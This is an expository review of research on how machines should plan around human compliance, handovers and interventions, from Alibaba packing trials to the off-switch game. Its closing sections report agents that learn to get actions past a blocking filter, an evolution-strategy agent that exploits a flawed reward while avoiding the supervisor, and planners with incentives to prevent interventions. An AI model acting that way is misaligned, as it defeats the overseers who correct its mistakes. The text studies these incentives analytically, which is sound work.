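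People sometimes do something between following advice and keeping to their habits, as when a driver speeds up, but by less than the car suggested. A yes-or-no choice between advice and habit leaves this out, but *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for it by giving a probability to every action the person might take, depending on the recommendation and the situation. If people always set their thermostat a degree warmer than advised, a machine should recommend 19 degrees to get 20.

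Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when the adherence level is unknown, the machine can protect against the worst case by planning for the lowest plausible value. This requires only a lower bound, but it can be overcautious. If adherence could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the cautious advice in the first example is to stay put, which guarantees 4 but gives up the chance of 7.2.

The true value is also hard to learn, because when the advice matches the person's habit, the machine can't tell whether they followed it or would have done the same anyway. A machine that cautiously advises everyone to stay put might therefore never discover that most of them would have followed its advice all the way to the 10. To find out, it would have to risk some advice that departs from the habit, much as Çelikok and colleagues' car tries the short road to see whether the passenger takes the wheel.

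### Larger boxes at Alibaba

The best field evidence for adjusting advice comes from the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers followed an algorithm's instructions on which box to use for each order and how to pack it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked, such as which items could fold or compress, and could fit an order into a smaller box than it recommended. In other cases they found the instructions too complicated or too much trouble to follow and took a larger box, which wasted time and material.

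The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box. For those orders, the new algorithm recommended a larger box from the start. It kept the original recommendations for the other orders, so workers could still use what they knew about soft or foldable items.

Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm for two weeks in August and September 2018. The Kellogg School of Management's listing of the paper, under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), puts the scale of the experiment at 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Sun and colleagues report that among the orders predicted to cause trouble, the share for which workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%. That is a fall of 5.7 percentage points, or 19.3% of the original rate. Average packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%. (The Kellogg listing has slightly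 different rates, 30.1% and 24.5%, which make the relative fall 18.6%.)

The packing time is the more important result. A worker given a larger box has less reason to switch, so the new algorithm was likely to reduce switching even if it didn't help the business. The time saved shows that it did help, although the 4.5% applies only to the targeted orders. Larger boxes can also raise material costs. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the savings from fewer delays outweigh this cost, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The article comes from the business school where one of the researchers worked.

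The predictions could have been more accurate. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the algorithm targeted orders with a more than 50% chance of being overruled. But workers using the old algorithm took a larger box for only 29.5% of the targeted orders, so the 50% was probably the prediction model's score, not a real probability. For most of these orders, the new algorithm recommended a larger box to a worker who would have managed with the smaller one.

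The experiment supports adjusting advice to what people will do, but it doesn't test the adherence-aware MDP. Packing one order has little effect on the next, and with a constant adherence level the model would have kept the original recommendations. Adjusting them worked because people were more likely to reject some boxes than others, and because switching boxes takes time.

### Why people reject good advice

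An adherence level only measures how often people follow advice, and the reasons they don't can call for opposite responses from the machine.

Some people reject advice because they have information the machine lacks. A store manager, for example, may have heard about a local event that will increase demand. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. About 10% of them did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, and those judges seemed more likely to use relevant private information. With people like this, a low adherence level can be a good sign. If the machine is wrong in 20% of cases and the person rejects its advice in only those cases, the adherence level is 0.8 and the rejections do no harm. The adherence-aware MDP would treat the same rejections as random returns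 to habit and might adjust its advice to avoid them.

But people don't reliably know when they have this advantage. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, describes earlier research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

Other people want something different from what the machine optimizes for. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of doctors who reordered their tasks to group similar ones. This saved them the mental effort of switching but may have lowered their productivity in the long run. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes warehouse managers who repeatedly overruled an AI system's staffing recommendations, particularly when following them might have left their own area short of workers. The managers also thought the warehouse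 changed too quickly for the system to give good advice, so it's hard to separate their goals from their doubts about the machine.

A third explanation is algorithm aversion, a general preference for human judgment over an algorithm's. In experiments discussed by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Dietvorst and colleagues first documented this aversion and later reduced it by giving people some control over the algorithm's output. In another experiment, people, especially experts, preferred their own judgment to advice from an algorithm or another person, which looks more like overconfidence than a dislike of machines.

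Even someone with no such bias may keep rejecting good advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical result by de Véricourt and Gurkan about a rational person trying to work out whether a machine is better than they are. Suppose the machine recommends a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if they do the biopsy, because otherwise there is no lab result for that patient.

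A doctor who distrusts the machine therefore collects less of the evidence that could change their mind. De Véricourt and Gurkan found conditions under which the doctor never learns how good the machine is and keeps overruling it some of the time. In some cases, the doctor's opinion of the machine keeps going up and down without settling. More experience doesn't solve this, because the doctor's choices determine which evidence they see. Following up patients who didn't have a biopsy would presumably help.

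People can also fail to follow advice they accept. Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2022), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, studied people who have instructions but aren't sure which situation they are in. A warehouse worker who has to turn left in one aisle and right in the next may turn the wrong way or stop to check if the aisles look alike. Giving the same direction in both aisles avoids the problem, though the route may be a little longer. Their planner searches for instructions like these, using measurements of how often people confuse each pair of situations. Their experiments with people supported the assumption that conflicting instructions lead to extra checking.

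People increasingly have other advice to weigh too. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a person who combines an adviser's recommendation with one from their own AI assistant. The adviser may then have to predict both what the assistant will recommend and what the person will do.

### Holding advice back

Sometimes a machine helps most by giving no advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the machine stay silent and presents algorithms that learn to advise only at critical moments. If people lose interest in a machine that advises too often, silence can also make them more likely to listen later.

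Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this second effect. Their example is a driver who gets collision warnings every time they pull into their own garage and eventually stops paying attention to any warning. In the model, the person makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some unfamiliar. By default, they always get the familiar ones right without help but get only 30% of the unfamiliar ones right. The machine's advice is always correct, and the person follows it with a probability equal to their current engagement, which changes as follows:

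- Advice the person didn't need lowers engagement by 30%.
- Advice that prevents a mistake raises it by 30% of the distance to 1.
- A mistake raises it by the same amount, whether the person ignored the advice or didn't get any.
- A correct decision without advice leaves it unchanged.

If a fully engaged person gets 20 unnecessary pieces of advice in a row, their engagement falls below 0.001. When they then face an unfamiliar decision, they ignore the advice and start listening again only after making some mistakes.

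The machine can't observe engagement, so it plans with a POMDP and infers engagement from the person's decisions. In one run of 100 decisions, which switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20, the person was right 91% of the time with this planner, 85% with a machine that always gave advice and 77% without advice. When Steyvers and Mayer varied the settings one at a time, the planner's lead over constant advice ranged from nothing to about 6 percentage points:

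| Setting | Planner | Always advise | Never advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes by 10% at a time | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Person gets 90% of familiar decisions right | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| Person gets 80% of familiar decisions right | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

In the default setting, the machine loses nothing by staying silent about familiar decisions, since the person gets them all right. In the third row, the planner still gave advice only half the time, even though this let the person make some mistakes it could have prevented. In the model, those mistakes also raise engagement, so the machine benefits from them later. This is milder than a robot that drops bottles on purpose, but a person might still object if they knew. In the last row, unaided mistakes were common enough that the planner always gave advice.

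All of this depends on the rules for engagement, which Steyvers and Mayer have not tested on people. The rules also assume that people can tell whether they would have made the right decision without help. Someone who can't might find unnecessary advice reassuring and stay engaged, or might not notice when the machine has saved them from a mistake.

*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) applies a similar idea to apps that recommend a treatment each day. A demanding recommendation can wear patients out and make them less likely to follow the next one. But following a recommendation can make them more confident and more likely to continue. Patients differ in how strongly they react, so the app has to learn each patient's pattern. It might sometimes do better to recommend something easy today, even if a harder exercise would bring more immediate benefit.

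### Advising someone whose goals are unknown

So far, the machine has had a definition of a good result. An assistant that helps an architect design a house starts without one, and the architect may not be able to explain the goal fully. It also has no record of the mistakes the architect tends to make. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant for this situation. It makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?" and learns from what the person does next.

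The assistant predicts the person's response in two steps. First, the person thinks of an action $a$ on their own, with actions that look better to them being more likely to come to mind. Then they compare it with the suggestion $a'$ and switch with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[Q(a')-Q(a)]\big)$$

where $Q$ is how good each action looks to the person and $\beta$ is how sharply they distinguish between them. With $\beta=1$, they accept a suggestion that looks 2 points better than their own idea 88% of the time, and one that looks 2 points worse 12% of the time. When the two look equally good, they switch half the time. In the centaur model, by contrast, an equally good proposal always goes ahead, because overriding it takes effort.

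$Q$ depends on both the person's goals and their biases, so a rejected suggestion is ambiguous. Suppose the assistant is helping someone plan a day trip and they turn down a museum. They may not like museums, or they may wrongly think this one is too far away. If they don't like museums, the assistant should stop suggesting them. If they have misjudged the distance, the assistant could first suggest something else near the museum, so that the museum looks close when it is suggested again.

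The assistant assigns a probability to each combination of goals and biases it considers possible. It plans with a version of the tree search that Çelikok and colleagues use, so it also accounts for what it will learn from each response. Their machine is given its reward in advance, whereas this assistant's reward depends on the person's unknown goals.

De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant on simulated people who were planning day trips or managing a shop's stock. These people earned more reward with the assistant than with machines that tried to learn their goals and then made all the decisions. An assistant that inferred people's biases also did better than one that didn't. Part of the reason may be that an adviser can be bolder, because a person can easily turn down a bad suggestion, whereas a machine that acts on a wrong guess about someone's goals does the damage directly.

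That protection depends on the person's judgment, and the simulated people followed the kind of rule the assistant was built to expect. Earlier theoretical work that De Peuter and Kaski cite has also shown that behaviour alone can't always separate goals from biases. If a person avoids museums because they dislike them, but the assistant infers that they have misjudged the distance, it will keep trying to get them to visit one.

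The researchers also tried a hybrid that could give advice and act on the task directly. It earned more than advice alone, but the person could no longer stop every bad decision by rejecting its advice.

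## The case for predicting interventions and handing over control

A machine that predicts a person will step in can let them take over instead of trying to prevent it. Suppose a driver always takes the wheel on snowy bridges. The car could choose a route without bridges, or it could drive to the bridge and prompt the driver to take over shortly before reaching it. The second option is better if the driver handles snow better than the car does.

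Planning around overrides works best when the machine is right and the person is wrong. The case for handovers starts with situations where the person notices something the machine misses or can do something it can't. The machine then uses its forecast of an intervention to decide who should act and when to ask.

### Planning to need help

In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) calls a machine semi-autonomous if it can work alone under some conditions but sometimes needs a person to finish the task. Many such machines don't include the person in their plans. A Roomba robot vacuum cleans one floor and stops, because its plan doesn't include someone carrying it upstairs. If it did, the Roomba could finish the ground floor, text its owner to ask for a lift, and keep cleaning.

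A machine that relies on help has to avoid situations where help comes too late. Zilberstein calls a state a dead end if the machine can't reach its goal from there even with a person's help, and calls any other state live. A Mars rover in safe mode stays in a live state by keeping its battery charged and waiting for instructions. If the battery runs flat and the rover can't recharge it, the rover has reached a dead end. Zilberstein wants planners to prioritize staying live over reaching the goal efficiently, so that the machine stays safe even when the person responds late or makes a mistake.

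People also need time to take over. According to research that Zilberstein cites, drivers who don't look across a curve 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. At 90 km/h, a car travels 200 metres in 8 seconds. If the driver was reading, the car would have to request a handover even earlier, so waiting until the driver is about to grab the wheel is probably too late.

Delay is a problem when control passes from the person to the machine, too. Provan and Sohége (2018), in *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy*, simulated a driver who falls asleep before a double lane change. Two methods gave the machine more control only as the car went off course, and both did badly, probably because the car was already in a bad position by then. Methods that gave the machine a large share of control throughout were barely affected.

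### When a handover is worth its cost

Banik and Hovakimyan, in *Shared Autonomy*, give a simple rule for switching. The machine should pass control to the person when

$$C_{\text{machine}}-C_{\text{person}}>c_{\text{switch}}$$

The first two terms are the expected total future costs if the machine or the person is in control, and the third is the cost of switching. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) also adds a cost for every step a person spends in control, because driving takes up their valuable attention throughout, not just at the handover.

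*Flip-Team* extends the rule to a person who can also take control without being asked. Let $\Delta$ be the difference on the left of the formula, which is the extra cost of leaving the machine in control. Taking over costs the person $h$ in effort, and a request from the machine costs a further $a$. If the person tries to take over unasked, they succeed with probability $p$, since the controls may be slow to respond. Compared with a person who is already in control, the pair can expect these extra costs:

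- $\Delta$ if the machine keeps control
- $h+(1-p)\Delta$ if the person tries to take over unasked
- $h+a$ if the machine asks and the person agrees

If $h$ is 3 and $a$ is 2, the costs are:

| $\Delta$ | Machine keeps control | Person tries unasked, $p=0.5$ | Person tries unasked, $p=0.9$ | Machine asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

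When $\Delta$ is 2, the machine should keep control. When it is 4, the person should step in if they are likely to succeed, and otherwise the machine should carry on. When it is 10, the person needs to be in control, so the machine should ask them to take over unless they can easily do so by themselves. So if the machine predicts that the person will step in successfully, it has a reason not to ask, because the request would add a burden without any benefit. Asking is most useful when an intervention would help a lot but probably won't succeed without the machine's cooperation.

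The person gives control back only if the machine would save at least $h+a$, which is 5 here. For smaller differences, whoever has control keeps it, which prevents control from repeatedly switching between them.

The theorem in *Flip-Team* is mistaken because it compares asking the person to take over only with the person taking over unasked, and never with leaving the machine in control. If $p$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 4.5, a machine following the theorem would hand over control at a loss of 5, when keeping control would lose only 4.5. If requests added no loss, it would hand over for almost any positive $\Delta$, however much effort that took the person. The fix is to also require that $\Delta$ be greater than $h+a$.

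*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, by the same researchers, uses the same formulas but interprets $p$ as the chance that the person chooses to step in, so an alert operator should take over for a smaller gain than a tired one. But the formulas count the full effort $h$ even when the person does nothing. If effort counts only when the person acts, the expected loss is $ph+(1-p)\Delta$. This is less than $\Delta$ whenever $\Delta$ is greater than $h$, so the value of $p$ doesn't affect whether stepping in is worthwhile.

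The researchers tested their rule on a simulated drone that had to hold its altitude. Switching control between a simulated person and the machine led to a lower total penalty than leaving either in control throughout. This was expected because an optimal switching rule can't do worse than never switching. The size of the reduction depends on the penalties the researchers chose. They didn't measure how readily real operators step in, and left that to future work.

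These rules also take the person's readiness as given, although a machine's requests can change it. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes readiness in the planner's state, much as the table-clearing robot keeps a belief about trust. The planner tracks who has the initiative, how responsive the person is, and whether the pair is recovering from a problem. In the paper's example, a person has to steer a robot across a snowy bridge by remote control. If the operator's attention is fading, the robot might wait, ask for confirmation or carry on alone, depending on how each choice would affect the operator's attention later.

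Shekhar and colleagues report that this is still an ordinary MDP, so standard methods can solve it. Their three-page paper leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version. Few researchers model the person in this much detail. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found only 10 that represented any uncertainty about the person.

### Helping before the person's goal is clear

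Handovers are less suitable when a person and a robot move the same arm many times a second. Blending their inputs avoids switching, but it can combine two good decisions into a bad one. If a person steers left around a tree and the machine steers right, averaging their inputs leads straight into the tree. Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa (2016), in *Minimizing user cost for shared autonomy*, argue that treating the person and the machine as independent decision-makers often makes the system frustrating to use.

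Blending methods also tend to wait until they are confident about what the person wants. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, developed a method that can help earlier. The robot assigns a probability $p(g)$ to each possible goal $g$ and chooses the action $a$ that minimizes

$$\sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

Here $x$ is the position of the arm, $u$ is the person's joystick input, and $Q_g$ is the cost still to come if the goal is $g$.

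Suppose a person is using a robot arm to eat, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that they want the strawberry and a 40% chance that they want the melon. Both are 10 seconds away, and the fork has to point down for either. If the robot spends the next 2 seconds moving towards one fruit, it will have 8 seconds left if it guessed right and 12 if it guessed wrong.

| What the robot does for 2 seconds | Average time left afterwards |
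|---|---|
| Waits until it is sure | 10 seconds |
| Moves towards the melon | 10.4 seconds |
| Moves towards the strawberry | 9.6 seconds |
| Turns the fork down | 8 seconds |

Turning the fork helps with both goals, so the robot can do it without knowing which fruit the person wants.

The calculation assumes that the robot will learn the goal right after its next action. This makes it fast enough to run 50 times a second, but the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because the person's joystick input keeps revealing more about the goal. The robot updates its belief about the goal using only that input and ignores where the arm has gone. Otherwise it could move towards the strawberry by itself and then treat the movement as evidence that the person wanted the strawberry.

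The researchers tested this with 22 people who used a joystick to line up a robot's fork with one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions at once, so people had to keep switching modes. They tried direct control, blending, the new method and a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself.

Blending helped during only 31% of the task. On average it took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and by then people had often done the hard part, turning the fork, themselves. With the new method, people succeeded more often and finished faster than with blending or direct control. The automatic robot was faster still, but one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

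People felt less in control with each increase in assistance. In the feeding task, they still preferred the new method to blending. In an easier task, 10 people used the arm to grasp objects. They were faster with the new method but tended to prefer blending, although that preference wasn't statistically significant. One disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own".

The robot could also be wrong about where a bite was. When its camera slightly misjudged the position, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. Its model allowed for uncertainty about which bite the person wanted but not about where the bites were, so it couldn't learn from the correction. Javdani and colleagues suggest that a robot would avoid some of these conflicts if it reduced its help when someone kept pushing against it.

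### Correcting a driver as little as possible

A safety filter lets the person act until they are about to do something dangerous, then changes their input. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built one for a racing simulator. It looks for the steering, throttle and brake settings $u$ that are closest to the driver's own while keeping the car safe:

$$\min_u\;\lVert u_{\text{human}}-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x,u)\ge\gamma V(x)$$

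$V(x)$ estimates how close the car will come to the track's edge or another car if it is driven as safely as possible from now on. $Q(x,u)$ estimates that distance if the car first carries out the input $u$. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the driver may use up this margin. Suppose the margin $V(x)$ is 2 metres and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the driver's input would reduce the margin to 1.5 metres, the filter replaces it with the most similar input that leaves 1.8 metres.

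Oh and colleagues compared this with a last-resort filter, which does nothing until the margin reaches zero and then ignores the driver's input completely. They assigned 83 people to one of the two filters or to no filter. Each person drove unassisted for five minutes, then for ten minutes in their assigned condition, then unassisted for another five.

| | Minimal filter | Last-resort filter | No filter |
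|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| Time during which the filter intervened | 30.3% | 19.7% | None |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 | None |

Drivers with the minimal filter had almost no accidents and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also felt more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter, even though their filter intervened about one and a half times as much. So the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much control someone has lost. Small corrections seem to bother people less than sudden ones.

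Drivers with no filter gave the highest average ratings for control. The difference between them and drivers with the minimal filter wasn't statistically significant, but groups of 25 and 29 could easily miss a small effect, so Oh and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the minimal filter doesn't reduce people's sense of control. Collision rates didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

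A driver also can't override the filter. The pair therefore isn't a centaur as Çelikok and colleagues define one, because their rules never take an option away from the person. If a driver swerved onto the grass to avoid a hazard the filter hadn't detected, the filter would steer the car back towards the hazard.

### Predicting when web users will step in

To hand over control at the right moment, a machine must predict accurately when people will want it. Guo and colleagues tried to predict this from their recordings of 20 people using a web agent. The recordings cover 400 tasks, with 2,748 actions by the agent and 1,476 by people. The predictions also draw on the four styles described earlier: hands-off, hands-on, collaborative and takeover.

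The researchers trained language models to look at the task so far, the current web page and the agent's next proposed action, and to predict whether the user would intervene. They left out hands-off users, who had no interventions to learn from. The test set had 251 steps, and people intervened at 37 of them. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall that the researchers report:

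| Predictor | Steps flagged | Interventions caught, out of 37 | Step accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 251 | 37 | 0.147 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B before training | About 221 | 34 | 0.239 | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 16 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 0.681 | 0.231 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 | 0.641 | 0.318 |

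The F1 score combines the share of flagged steps that were real interventions with the share of interventions the model flagged. A perfect predictor scores 1.

The trained Gemma model is exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention, because it caught 8 interventions but also raised 8 false alarms. Its F1 score is only a little better than that of a rule that always predicts an intervention.

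Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%. These figures are percentage points, and they are measured against untrained models that were far less accurate than a baseline that never predicts an intervention. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.239 to 0.853, mainly because it stopped predicting an intervention at nearly every step.

F1 may not be the right measure for an agent that has to decide whether to ask. Gemini caught 13 more interventions than the trained Gemma model but raised 66 more false alarms. Gemini would be the better choice if catching one more intervention were worth at least five unnecessary questions, which might be true for an agent that makes payments but not for one that looks up the weather. Guo and colleagues also scored how well each model timed its predictions, with larger penalties for false alarms that came long before the real intervention.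 The trained Gemma model scored 0.303 and Claude 0.293, too small a difference to rank them on 37 interventions. All the commercial models they tested are now well behind the best available, so newer ones might do better.

Training separate models for different styles seemed to help. The hands-on and collaborative models each did best with users of their own style. The takeover model did worse than the hands-on one, probably because the takeover group's data contained only 11 intervention steps.

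The researchers then built predictions into the web agent, so it asked for input only when an intervention seemed likely. Ratings from its sixteen users averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original agent. On a 7-point scale, agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25. The underlying agent was the same, so Guo and colleagues attribute the whole gain to modelling interventions.

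The study's design doesn't support that conclusion. Nobody was randomly assigned to an agent. Only four of the 16 participants had used the original agent, and those four had chosen to return from an earlier group of 20. The other 12 had nothing to compare the new agent with. People may also have liked the new agent because it asked less often, whether or not it asked at the right moments. A better test would randomly assign some people to an agent that asks as often as the new one but at random moments.

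Predictions of when a person will intervene are hard to judge when interventions are rare. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the vast majority of its requests to run a command, so a predictor that always predicted approval would usually be right.

### Stopping a coding agent before the damage is done

Even a perfect forecast of when people step in wouldn't show when they should. People tend to react to problems they can see, and those may appear too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7 and could no longer recover by around step 12, but the first visible failure came at around step 16. A user who waited for that failure would take over at what Zilberstein calls a dead end.

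Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict when an intervention would help, regardless of whether a user would make one. It checks each action that a coding agent proposes and does one of three things:

- It allows the action.
- It blocks the action and tells the agent what to fix.
- It pauses the agent and asks a person for missing information, a preference or permission.

GPT-5.5 labeled each action in past runs, using what happened afterward to judge whether stepping in would make the agent more likely to finish the task. The small model learned to match these labels without seeing the outcome. Under this rule, an imperfect action doesn't justify an intervention if the agent is already fixing the problem. People checked the proposed interventions and rejected about a quarter of them. But each past run shows only what happened without the intervention, so the labels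 are still educated guesses about what would have happened with it.

The researchers tested the model on 50 ordinary programming tasks and on 100 tasks with important details removed, where the agent often has to ask:

| Coding agent | Ordinary tasks solved, alone | With the small model | Tasks with missing details solved, alone | With the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
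| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

With Qwen3-Coder, the small model intervened 242 times on the ordinary tasks. Of these interventions, 109 were rated helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Eight tasks went from failure to success and one went from success to failure. If the interventions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Badly chosen interventions can be worse than none. Another method, which commented on the agent's work every five steps, intervened 284 times, but only three of those interventions were helpful. It turned one failure into a success and six successes into failures.

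The exact size of the gain is uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues tried reusing earlier results to save computation, the small model changed only 13 of 896 decisions in a matched comparison, but solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. The strongest agent gained the least, solving three more tasks in each set.

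## The case against planning around interventions

A coding agent trained with an automatic checker may learn to write better code, or it may only learn which actions the checker allows. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an experiment in which an agent learned to get actions past a filter meant to block them. A person who can intervene is in a similar position to the filter. A machine that counts interventions as losses when it plans has a reason to prevent them, including those that would have corrected its mistakes.

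Some researchers conclude that the machine should not plan around a person's interventions. Others would let it do so, but have it treat each intervention as evidence about what the person wants.

### Interventions as losses

Langlois and Everitt describe the problem with a modified-action MDP, an ordinary MDP plus a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$. The function gives the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the machine's policy is $\pi$. It equals the policy when there is no supervisor, but a supervisor may replace the action the machine chose with a different one. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the machine would behave in other states before letting it act.

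Suppose a car can take a main road or a back road. A completed trip earns 10 on the main road and 7 on the back road. A supervisor watches only the main road and stops half of the car's trips there. A stopped trip earns 0.

An algorithm that directly maximizes reward looks for the policy with the highest total reward, given everything that happens to the car. The main road earns an average of 5, so the car takes the back road. Its reward function doesn't include supervision, so the car avoids the supervisor only because stopped trips earn less.

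Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive, a preference for situations in which interventions restrict the machine less. An adversarial policy incentive is a preference for behaviour that avoids an intervention at that moment. Both terms also apply to earlier examples in which the machine looked helpful. A car that detours to keep its passenger from taking the wheel near the doughnut shop has an adversarial state incentive, and a machine that proposes B because the person would override A has an adversarial policy incentive. These choices can backfire when the machine is wrong.

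### Why Q-learning ignores interventions

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from experience, has neither incentive. It estimates a value for every action in every state, and looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The function $\mathcal{P}_A$ doesn't appear in this equation. When the supervisor replaces "drive on" with "stop", Q-learning updates its estimate for "stop", the action taken, and not its estimate for "drive on". It calculates the value of being on the main road from the best action there, whether or not the supervisor would allow that action. The main road therefore stays at 10 and the back road at 7, and the car keeps taking the main road however often the supervisor stops it.

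Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. According to them, Orseau and Armstrong first proved this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for interruptions that temporarily replace the machine's policy with another. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to any kind of modification to the machine's actions, including by supervisors who react to the whole policy. Ignoring interventions can be useful when a supervisor keeps a car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards, because the car doesn't learn to rely on the supervisor.

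The proof requires every action to be taken repeatedly in every state, which is impossible if the supervisor always blocks an action. It also covers only the version of Q-learning that stores a separate value for each state and action, not the neural networks behind current AI agents.

Small differences between algorithms can determine whether a machine learns to avoid interventions. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, values a state by the next action instead of the best one. It can learn to avoid states where people intervene if it uses the action actually taken, even when a person imposed it, but it ignores interventions, as Q-learning does, if it uses the action its own policy would have chosen.

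*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain what it means to keep interventions out of the plan. A system can adapt to an intervention it knows about before it settles on a policy, but not to one that comes afterwards. Q-learning encounters interventions throughout training, yet it produces a policy suited to a world where every intervention is a surprise. Kenton and colleagues also point out that most trained policies are frozen, so the training process usually adapts rather than the finished machine. But a machine that keeps planning while it works, like Çelikok and colleagues' car, can still adapt to interventions after training.

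Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms on a simulated task with a flawed reward function, where exploiting the flaw earned more than doing the task properly. A supervisor tested each policy and aborted the task if it failed. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept stopping it. An evolution strategy, which maximizes reward directly, learned to exploit the flaw without triggering an intervention and earned the most. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may still be preferable, because its failures make it obvious that something is wrong with the reward.

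### Interventions as evidence

A supervisor usually has a reason for stopping a car. A Q-learning agent can't learn that reason, because it treats its rewards as correct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot instead tries to maximize the value of its actions to a person, while uncertain what that value is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

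For example, suppose the robot has a plan that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. The person knows which it is.

- Acting earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off earns 0.
- Deferring earns 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two options:

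$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

Here $U$ is what the plan is worth to the person, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that they let it go ahead. In the example, $\Delta$ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad.

Deferring to a person works only if their choice depends on what the plan is worth. If they flipped a coin to decide whether to allow a plan worth −2, deferring would earn −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 from switching off. A robot that treats interventions as unrelated to the plan's value never gains anything by allowing them.

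The robot in the off-switch game plans around interventions in the sense that it predicts what the person will do. But unlike the machine in the centaur model, which usually incurs an override cost, the robot expects to gain from an intervention, so it has no reason to prevent one.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring then earns

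$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)\times 10-0.4\,\varepsilon\times 20=6-14\varepsilon$$

This is 4.6 if the person errs 10% of the time and 0.4 if they err 40% of the time. It reaches zero at an error rate of 3/7, or about 43%. Above that rate, the robot does better by switching itself off.

A more confident robot gains less from deferring and can tolerate fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Acting earns | Deferring earns, if the person never errs | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
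|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
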